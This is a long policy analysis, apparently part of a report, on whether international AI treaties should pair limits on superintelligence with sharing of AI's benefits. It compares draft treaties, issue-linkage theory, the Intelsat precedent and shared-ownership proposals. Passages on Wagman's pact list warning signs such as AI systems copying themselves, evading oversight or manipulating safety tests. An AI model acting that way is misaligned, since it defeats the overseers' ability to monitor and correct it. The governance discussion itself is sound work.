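Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from beneficence, the duty to do good. If people can achieve something extraordinarily good with only a minor sacrifice, they ought to do it, and the developers of advanced AI may be in that position. For example, about one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. By a rough calculation, giving each of them an extra dollar a day would cost at most about $300 billion a year, which is under 0.3% of world output. If AI made the world 1% richer, the gain would be more than three times that cost.

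The world could already afford that sum but doesn't pay it, so rich countries' poor record on aid weakens this argument too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues answer that governments and companies are more likely to accept redistribution and carry it out if they commit before the gains arrive. While nobody knows who will win, a promise to share insures everyone against losing. That reasoning weakens as the leaders pull ahead, because a company that expects to win has little reason to insure itself.

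Developers can also object that their costs are not minor. Advanced models are very expensive to build, and a duty that took too much of the return could discourage investment in the next one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the potential gains, and they want inventors to receive a fair return. But they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters.

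Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that sharing the benefits of AI would repay a debt. AI companies rely on centuries of logic and mathematics, publicly funded research, data from the internet, and the work of miners and teachers around the world. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public benefit don't usually owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale for commercial gain.

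That seems right about the companies, but it is harder to show that they owe a debt to everyone on earth. A baby, or a fisherman on a remote island, may have contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that no one can trace each contribution, so the best practical approach is to share with everyone. But being unable to trace who contributed doesn't show that everyone did. They concede that the debt may not extend to everyone unless humanity also owns some natural resources in common.

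Their argument from birthplace avoids this problem. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as a child in a rich country, through no fault of its own, and people with better luck have a responsibility to make things fairer. This would be a reason for any kind of aid, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh focus on technology because they think it has unusually large effects on people's prospects, and because other transfers on the necessary scale aren't happening.

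The arguments from beneficence, debt and birthplace would justify a global fund even if no treaty ever limited AI, so they give little reason to put sharing and limits in the same treaty. The claim to compensation gives more reason to do so, because it arises from the limits.

### Putting fairness into an agreement

Adan and colleagues define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", in a framework published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025. The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains; technology transfer and capacity building, which would help countries use AI and develop their own; and non-proliferation, which means preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A country could therefore have a fair claim to AI's gains but no claim to a model that helps people make pathogens.

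The pillars can conflict. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that draws on an expert workshop, recommends that India use its summit to commit governments to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licensing. Open weights transfer technology very effectively, but nobody can recall them if a model turns out to be dangerous. The Initiative reduces this problem by prioritising efficient baseline models that countries could adapt for health, farming or schools. It also suggests patent pools, which helped to spread medicines, and a review, led by Global Majority countries, of AI's harms and benefits. These summit proposals are not binding.

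Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a binding instrument. Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols with detailed commitments, as they did on climate change. The overall objective would be "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. The proposal lists nine possible protocols under three aims:

- To realise and share the benefits, protocols could cover access to AI tools and skills, the use of AI for global public goods, and the distribution of productivity gains.
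- To reduce the risks, they could cover public safety, concentrations of power, manipulation by highly persuasive AI, and military uses.
- To make decisions inclusive, they could establish legitimate ways of deciding on future AI and a global discussion about human-level and sentient systems.

The public safety protocol would be an early priority because the harm could be extreme and could come soon, and because every country wants to avoid catastrophe. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Governments could treat the lowest tier as they liked, and developers would need a licence for the next tier. Only an international laboratory could develop and run systems in the third tier. Nobody could build a system in the top tier until adequate safeguards existed.

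Separate protocols make agreement easier, but they let a state sign up to safety and put off benefit sharing, perhaps indefinitely. Poorer countries that had accepted the safety rules would then have lost whatever leverage their signatures gave them. Delaying benefit sharing also fits poorly with the advice to secure promises of redistribution before the gains arrive. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that governments can negotiate several protocols at once, and the international laboratory they propose would use its systems for shared global priorities. But a poor country worried that the benefits might never follow would do better to insist that the safety and benefit protocols take effect together.

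### What a right of access would have to specify

An enforceable right has to specify what people are entitled to, who is entitled to it, who must provide it, and what happens if the provider fails. International law already contains something close to this. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made a similar right a treaty obligation, though the United States never ratified it. Human rights also support a narrower claim than the Central Claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that people yet need AI to secure their basic rights in most ordinary cases, and a claim based on basic needs ends once those needs are met.

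OpenAI has also proposed a right to AI. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, the company's head of policy compares AI to electricity and clean water (Lehane, 2025). Lehane thinks everyone should have useful, free AI tools, though this "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". His framework covers compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety, but it doesn't identify anyone a person could hold to account. Several of its concrete demands are for governments to adopt AI, open their data and approve data centres and energy projects faster.

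Lehane addressed the article to US policymakers. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that he later included free access to basic AI tools in proposals for American candidates. A student in Malawi can use a free chatbot for as long as the company offers it, and has nobody to complain to if it stops. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI hopes for a future in which many countries can "build, benefit, and hold power", but a free chatbot wouldn't make that possible.

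The table compares Lehane's proposal with the benefit clause in Miotti's draft treaty and with an invented clause that a tribunal could apply.

| | "Right to AI" | Article VII of the draft treaty | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to what? | Useful, free AI tools | Potential benefits of safe AI | A monthly allowance on any model that its developer sells at home |
| For whom? | Everyone | The whole world | Public clinics and schools in member states |
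| Who must provide it? | Nobody in particular | Every member state, in good faith | The state that hosts the developer |
| What if they don't? | No remedy | No remedy in the article | A tribunal pays the clinics and schools from a deposit |

To become enforceable, the invented clause leaves out private users and puts the duty on a government that doesn't own the models. That government would have to require its companies to supply them. The clause would also need a rule for emergencies. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by the T7, a group that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses because a few providers can restrict or withdraw access. When the US government cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a continuity clause might have required it to let foreign hospitals keep using an older model.

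### Borders, dependence and unreliable governments

Many people think a government owes far more to its own citizens than to foreigners. One reason is that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws, so it has to justify to them how those laws divide wealth and opportunity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the world economy also has coercive rules, in the form of treaties and sanctions, and that nobody can easily opt out of its effects. Someone who rejects that comparison might still accept the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people owe a minimal concern to anyone who faces starvation or early death from a preventable disease. That view would support sending vaccines, but probably not sharing an AI company's profits.

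Others defend a broader duty. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on scholarship about a moral duty of mutual support that gives special consideration to countries with weaker starting positions. Poorer states can't provide health care or social security as fully as rich ones, however sincerely they recognise those rights. That is a good reason to help, but it doesn't establish how much help is enough.

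States can act without settling the philosophical question, because a government that ratifies a treaty takes on its duties whether or not it had them before. But governments need a reason to ratify. Wiaterek and Snoeij admit that global justice "barely influences decision-making", and they look for countries with enough market power to make demands. Their main candidate is India, OpenAI's second-largest market. If they are right, arguments from fairness may shape what poorer countries ask for, but those countries will still need bargaining power to get it.

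Dependence remains a danger even when the giver means well. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that the panel thinks the gap between countries includes their ability to build computing infrastructure, train people and regulate AI. Sharing chips and expertise would narrow that gap, but it is hard to reconcile with non-proliferation.

Dependence isn't always a reason to refuse, though. Many countries rely on imported medicines and are better off than they would be without them. The danger depends on whether a country has an alternative when the supply stops. A clinic that can switch to another supplier or an older open model would lose some quality. But a health ministry that had dismissed its specialists because the AI was better could be left with no one to treat patients.

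Benefits may also reach a recipient's government but not its citizens. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) lists corruption and weak institutions among the reasons that advanced AI would not end inequality by itself. Money from an AI fund would resemble oil revenue, which lets rulers spend without taxing their citizens or answering to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count the freedom of national elites to take income from natural resources among the injustices of the world economy, and a fund that paid the same elites would repeat that practice.

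A fund could pay individuals or clinics directly, and under the Central Claim the entitlement belongs to people rather than states. But governments negotiate treaties, and a government that received nothing itself would have less reason to sign one or to let a foreign fund operate on its territory. It could also block the payments. Direct payments over the internet would miss people without a connection, including some with the strongest claims.

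## The case for a treaty confined to risk

A government could accept that poorer countries deserve a share of AI's gains and still want to negotiate that share separately. Advocates of a narrow treaty think that limiting the most dangerous systems is already hard, and that tying the limits to a dispute about money could prevent agreement on either. Their argument is about how many issues one treaty can settle, so it doesn't depend on what countries owe each other.

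### Speed, numbers and vetoes

In an essay for Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. He thinks governments could still enforce one. The chip supply chain depends on TSMC and on a single Dutch company, ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti warns that algorithms and chips keep improving, so within a few years a superintelligence project might be too small to find.

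Delay would make a treaty on AI risk harder to verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, has published a draft treaty that would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to about a third each year. If an argument over how to distribute AI's benefits delayed the treaty by two years while research continued, inspectors would have to find clusters of about two chips to get the same assurance.

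That calculation assumes that negotiating distribution causes the delay, which may be wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and governments that aren't negotiating limits lose no time by discussing benefits. The argument is stronger after a near-disaster, when leaders might want a deal within weeks and few would want to design a global fund in that time.

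A narrow treaty could also start with very few members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty between the two would therefore give them time to recruit everyone else, whereas a treaty that distributes benefits worldwide needs terms that dozens of donors and recipients will accept.

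Each added subject also gives someone another reason to refuse. If negotiators have a 90% chance of settling each subject, independent of the others, and must settle all of them to get a treaty, their chance of getting one falls to 59% with five subjects. For the United States to ratify it, the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present, and both houses of Congress would also have to vote for any money the treaty promised.

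Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, proposes keeping the agenda short. She doesn't expect the United States and China to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. She thinks they could agree on preventing catastrophe, because neither gains from an AI system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon.

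Under Wagman's pact, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If these signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to make compliance in each country's interest. The two countries could agree to all of this without agreeing on what AI's gains are for.

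A treaty confined to risk still requires governments to agree on measurements that are hard to take. A company can count chips, but "the share of research that AI does by itself" depends on who does the counting, and a government that wanted to continue AI development could dispute the figure. Leaving out distribution removes one source of argument, but the treaty could still fail over risk.

### Safety as the benefit

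Supporters of a narrow treaty can answer the demand for benefits by pointing out that survival is itself a benefit. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. For a country of 20 million people, removing a 10% risk of extinction would save an expected two million lives, more than any plausible aid programme could. Miotti relies on the same idea when he says that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government.

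This benefit can't reward a country for signing, though, because the country gets it anyway. If the United States and China prevent a catastrophe, people in Brazil are safer whether or not Brazil joined. Economists call this a public good, and governments are often willing to let others pay for one. The benefit also looks small to a government that doubts the danger. A minister who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 will compare the treaty with the hospitals and export industries that AI might bring, and may decide against signing.

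An opinion article in the South China Morning Post shows that a treaty proposal can leave out distribution even when the people making it care about the issue. The article says that AI could lift billions of people out of poverty "if we manage to spread this wealth fairly", but it asks Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to sign a conditional treaty, much like the one Scholefield and colleagues recommend, with no provision for spreading the wealth. The treaty would still give China something it wants, by replacing the controls on computing power that Washington now imposes alone with controls that apply equally to both countries.

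### What the draft treaties offer

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the ideal treaty as one that prevents the danger, lets countries check on each other and doesn't cost much. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, and none of them obliges a state to transfer technology or money to another. The preamble speaks of "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, and several articles then protect uses of AI that already exist:

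- Article IV lets a technical body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some exempt projects could exceed the general ceiling on training.
- Article VI presumes that chip sales between members will be approved and that sales to non-members will not.
- Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

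These provisions leave people free to benefit from AI if they can already build or buy it. Article XIII specifies that members won't gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, which is the nearest thing to a transfer.

The appendices go slightly further. One describes a path to the treaty, which Scher and colleagues call hypothetical, in which countries pool resources so that some can gain from AI without paying for their own programme. Another suggests that governments compensate people and companies that hand in their chips. A start-up in Bangalore might receive money for its chips while India received nothing for giving up the chance to train a large model.

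Scher and colleagues nevertheless call the right to own and make chips a "positive incentive" to join. Outsiders would lose access to new chips and, according to the commentary, members could also bar them from renting chips over the internet or using AI models. A country that developed superintelligence anyway could face sanctions and, as a last resort, a military strike on its facilities. So the draft uses benefits to encourage restraint, but mostly by threatening to take away what countries can buy today. This resembles the tactic Dennis and colleagues call cynical, although here the restriction would have a real safety purpose and would also bind the leaders in AI.

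The draft also makes it harder for a state to take the benefits and leave. A member that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A nuclear-armed state might not comply.

Miotti's 2023 draft does have a benefit article, and the table sets it beside the MIRI text. FLOP stands for floating-point operations.

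| | Miotti's draft (2023) | Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Scrutiny of smaller projects | From 10^21 FLOP | From 10^22 FLOP |
| Reporting of chips | States report "large concentrations" | States register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the list every 90 days |
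| Inspection | States promise to negotiate a protocol | Continuous checks at declared sites, plus up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country |
| Benefits | States collaborate "in good-faith" on global distribution | No duty to share, only protection for permitted uses and trade |

The 2023 draft sets precise thresholds but is vague after that. Article IX, for example, only requires states to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. The benefit article is as vague as some of the articles on risk, so its vagueness alone doesn't prove that Miotti cared less about benefits.

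By 2025, Scher and colleagues had turned the loose promises about chips and inspection into deadlines and numbers. Nobody had done the same for benefits, though a treaty could have. Within 120 days, states could register the models that members may use, then update the list every 90 days and let the technical body investigate when access stopped. A negotiator from a poorer country could fairly ask why a treaty that can count chips to the nearest sixteen can't also count the clinics with access to a model.

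### Letting trade carry the benefits

One argument is that a treaty doesn't have to distribute AI because companies want to sell it abroad. The United States already supports such sales. Under an executive order on promoting "the American AI technology stack", the Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of companies sell complete AI packages to foreign buyers.

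Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes the program's terms. A standing group of companies must cover five layers, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications for fields such as health care. Foreign companies may take part unless they are in China or under Chinese control. The government presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is of US origin. The Commerce Secretary decides, after consulting other officials, whether the package serves the national interest.

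In return, the government introduces sellers to foreign officials, speeds up its review of their export licences and directs them to federal finance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes the intended customers as "trusted foreign buyers". A package has a stronger claim to support if it targets a market where American involvement could win a sale from Chinese competitors. A poor country that Chinese suppliers were trying to sell to might therefore get more attention than an equally poor one they had ignored.

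Applications closed on 30 June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78. On 17 November the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), reported that the Commerce Department had chosen a first batch of 33. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI Firms* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic might be among them. Companies could begin applying for specific opportunities abroad on 30 November. These sources describe the selection of sellers, and none reports a completed sale. At the end of 2026, the programme was still too new to show whether it would bring AI to countries that wouldn't otherwise have it.

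Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government might simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A supporter of a narrow treaty could take this as a sign that trade works without help, but companies pursue such deals where customers can pay. A programme that only sped up these deals would do little for a clinic with no budget for software, and a company or government could still end the clinic's access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

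Trade under this programme also can't reward China, whose restraint matters most after that of the United States. The MIRI draft might do more, since its presumption in favour of chip sales between members would cover American sales to China. However, the presumption wouldn't oblige anyone to sell, and any member of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could sign the treaty and keep its export controls.

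A treaty limited to risk might still increase trade indirectly. Governments restrict chip exports partly because they can't see what buyers do with the chips. If inspectors could verify that a data centre in Nairobi or Shenzhen was only running permitted models, that reason would weaken. The treaty would then help spread AI's benefits even if it had no terms on distribution, provided that safety was the real reason for the restrictions and not an excuse for holding back a competitor.

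### The reply from issue linkage

Supporters of a combined treaty reply that a narrow one may never get enough signatures. Suppose state A is ahead in AI and fears a catastrophe, while state B is behind and hopes to catch up. Each puts a value on two measures, limits on AI and transfers of benefits from A to B:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits alone | +5 | −2 |
| Transfers alone | −3 | +4 |
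| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B refuses a treaty that contains only limits, and A refuses one that contains only transfers. A treaty that contains both leaves each state 2 better off than it would be with no deal. Combining the subjects therefore removes both vetoes, although adding a subject seemed likely to create another.

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out this logic in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), which presents linkage as a way round the uneven gains that block many agreements when governments can't pay each other. In the example, A could also give B cash worth 3 for accepting limits, leaving A with 2 and B with 1. But a legislature that would never vote to pay a rival might accept a package that includes access to American models, especially if the access costs A less than it is worth to B.

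The best-known statistical test of issue linkage is Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), which studies European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Treaty databases normally record only the talks that succeeded, so they cannot show whether an offer helped. Poast therefore collected evidence on failed negotiations and combined it with a database of concluded alliances. He then used matching, which compares cases that are similar except for the factor under study, here an offer to link trade to the alliance. Such offers substantially raised the probability of an agreement.

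This evidence is useful because it includes failed negotiations, but it comes from alliances. Allies promise to help each other in a war, and they can tell whether an ally has kept that promise without searching its data centres. Some talks may also have failed without leaving a record. Matching can only account for differences that a researcher can measure, so if diplomats offered trade concessions mainly when they sensed that a deal was close, the offers would look more effective than they were. Finally, the evidence is about signing agreements, and for AI the harder problem is keeping them.

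### When linkage defeats agreement

James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues or parties to a negotiation can rule out a deal as well as make one possible. Small changes to the example are enough to rule one out.

Suppose B comes to fear a catastrophe too, and values limits at +1 instead of −2. Both states would now sign a narrow treaty. But if B still insists on transfers that A values at −6, the package is worth −1 to A, so A refuses it and neither government gets the limits it wanted.

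A third state can also prevent a deal. State C gains 3 from limits but, as a rich country, must pay 4 to help fund the transfers, so the package is worth −1 to C. The others can proceed without C if it is small and peripheral, but probably not if it is the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A could take over 1.5 of C's costs, which would leave A and C with 0.5 each, but one expensive amendment would then be enough to make the deal fail.

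Doubt has a similar effect. If B thinks the transfers have only a 50% chance of arriving, they are worth 2 to it, which just offsets what B loses from the limits.

A government that wants no limits at all can also negotiate in bad faith, demanding transfers that it knows others will reject and then blaming them for the failure. It would find it harder to hide its opposition if the treaty covered only limits.

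Whether linkage helps or harms therefore depends largely on whether the states that must sign would accept limits alone. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the danger better, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions if that fails. On that view, B's −2 reflects a misunderstanding that evidence can correct. People who favour a package think it reflects a real loss, which B would still care about after seeing evidence about extinction. Both could be right about different countries, and a country's willingness to accept limits alone could change after an accident.

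### Limits first, benefits later

A compromise would be to sign the limits now and negotiate benefit protocols afterwards, much as Cass-Beggs and colleagues' framework convention would allow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a sequence for the limits in which the United States and China would begin with promises such as not using AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels, then test ways of verifying limits. Other countries would join once the two had an agreement. Talks about benefits could run alongside the later stages without delaying the first.

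In the example, B could lose its leverage this way. If B signs the limits first, A already has its 5, and a later protocol would only leave A worse off by 3. If B waits outside, the outcome depends on how much its signature still matters to A. Suppose the limits that the United States and China accept already give A 4 of its 5. B's signature is then worth only 1 to A, so A won't give up 3 to get it.

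The MIRI draft would make this worse for countries that join later. Only the Executive Council can adopt amendments, and it must do so unanimously. Other members can recommend a benefit protocol but can't force a vote on one. A member that left in protest would have to give up its large chip clusters.

B could protect itself by accepting the limits for a fixed period, perhaps the three years before the draft's first review conference, and renewing them only if a benefit protocol is in force. But a dispute about money could then end the safety rules, which a narrow treaty was meant to prevent. A safer version would include modest transfers that begin automatically on a fixed date unless members agree on something better. A would then have a reason to negotiate if it disliked the default terms, and a deadlock would cost it money but leave the limits in force. The default would have to be small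 enough for the US Senate to accept and large enough for B to care about, and there may be no such amount.

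## The case for shared ownership and joint development

Advocates of shared ownership want to settle who will own the most advanced AI before anyone builds it, so that other countries needn't rely on a promise or later negotiations. If Brazil held 2% of the company or laboratory that built such a system, Brazil would own 2% of the profits as they arrived.

The host state could still seize the property, as it could with the equity fund that Dennis and colleagues describe. Some proposals therefore have several governments develop AI together, so that no single government holds all the chips, staff and model weights. In Justen's terms, non-voting shares are benefit sharing, and joint control is power sharing.

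### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people are paid for.) Nobody else could train a model above a compute limit, and the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in Miotti's draft treaty. Members would require cloud companies to block larger training runs and would deny advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

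The United States and China could start MAGIC with a small coalition, provided they committed early to letting every other country join. The laboratory would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build stronger ones; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments found with narrow AI systems. Telling one more country about a discovery costs almost nothing, so MAGIC could give every member the same information. General-purpose systems might later automate much of the economy, and members would then have to divide the profits fairly.

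The proposal contains no formula for dividing those profits or for setting votes and contributions. India has about 18% of the world's people but produces about 4% of its output, so its share would depend heavily on whether the members chose population or output as the basis. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

### How Intelsat divided a new technology

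Governments once agreed on formulas like these for communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite system. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to technical information and the right to own ground stations. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

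Votes depended on use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1%, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. The United States could block anything, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then proceed without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

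The United States kept developing countries out of the talks that founded Intelsat because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Those that joined later got few votes, but they did get a service that the market might not have provided. Forethought thinks the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the American telephone company AT&T. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. The satellites it was developing also needed much more expensive ground stations. Intelsat used satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which work with simpler stations, and it covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

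The founding agreement also required the United States to convene talks on a permanent agreement. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Voting remained weighted in the bodies that handled investment and daily management.

So the United States kept its promise to give up control, which is some evidence against the fear that leading states always break such promises. But everyone involved had expected American dominance in satellites to shrink, and by 1973 the United States already had the system it wanted. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to accept a similar deadline.

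Intelsat's service to poorer countries contributed to its privatization in 2001. Its rules barred it from charging different prices in different places, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poorer ones, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries, which could now use regional satellites and fibre-optic cables instead, stopped supporting this arrangement. The Cold War was also over, so the United States had less need to use satellite service to win support abroad. Poorer countries had votes in Intelsat, but not enough to guarantee cheap service once the richest members no longer had a reason to provide it.

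### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on this history, though it calls the proposal tentative and probably wrong in its specifics. The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

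The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside it. The United States would pay for and own 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. The project would sell 23% in stages to other governments and to companies, but companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go free to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not attacked members or trained frontier models without permission. Half of that would be divided equally between countries and half by population.

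Those countries could also buy access to the project's models through an API, and members would commit not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or choosing the values it should follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to reach two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States alone would have 67.5% of the votes. The requirement for founders' agreement would then be the only restraint on it, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that requirement out.

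### Shares for anyone who can buy them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes using an existing structure, the company with international shareholders. One or more companies would develop AGI under the host government's regulations. People, pension funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the host, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

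Different shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy shares with ten or a thousand votes. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Spreading data centres across several countries would make the promise harder to break, as would technical controls that shut the machines down unless enough countries regularly sent a signal to keep them running.

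Bostrom points out that the current situation already resembles this model. Many companies that develop AI or supply its developers are publicly traded, so moving closer to his ideal wouldn't require a treaty. That is a practical advantage, but it also means open investment doesn't limit what companies build, so governments would have to add limits separately.

### Public research and many developers

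The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", would share the knowledge of how to build advanced AI, which the other designs mostly keep secret. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and described its aim of spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040.

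Public research is supposed to let governments see what companies are doing and enforce limits. The plan also tries to get most further progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because algorithms are information, which is hard to contain. Both sides accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that recalls nuclear deterrence and implies that each could destroy the other's computing power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, say very fast economic growth would continue during the delay.

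The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the story assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. One commenter on the essay doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would object to the possibility of being outvoted.

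| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops advanced AI? | One international laboratory | Companies hired by the project | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Dozens of companies |
| Who decides? | Member states, with no voting rule proposed | States in proportion to shares, with the United States holding 52% | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Governments, starting with a deal between the United States and China |
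| Who pays? | Member states, with no formula proposed | States and companies that buy shares | Private and public investors | Mainly the companies |
| Who gains? | Members, "equitably" | Shareholders, with 10% reserved for countries in good standing | Shareholders and the host's tax authority | Companies that catch up, their countries and their customers |
| What happens to outsiders? | Members deny them advanced chips | They get access if they stop frontier training and lose AI trade if they don't | They can buy shares | They can read the research |

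### What a country without capital would get

Forethought's design is the only one of the four that reserves a definite share for countries that can't pay. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion a year and 190 countries were in good standing. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would receive roughly 0.04% of the shares, which would pay $400 million a year, or about $18 per person. Dividing the shares equally between countries produces odd results, since Tuvalu's 10,000 or so inhabitants would get more than $25,000 each.

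All the reserved shares together would pay $100 billion, about a third of the cost of giving an extra dollar a day to everyone in extreme poverty. But Malawi would have almost no influence, because its free shares wouldn't earn it a seat on the governing board, which would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment.

Under Bostrom's model, Malawi would have to buy its stake. If an AI company were worth $5 trillion, 0.04% of it would cost $2 billion, more than a tenth of what Malawi produces in a year. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but he compares open investment with what he sees as the realistic alternative, a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a value of 0.90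 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96.

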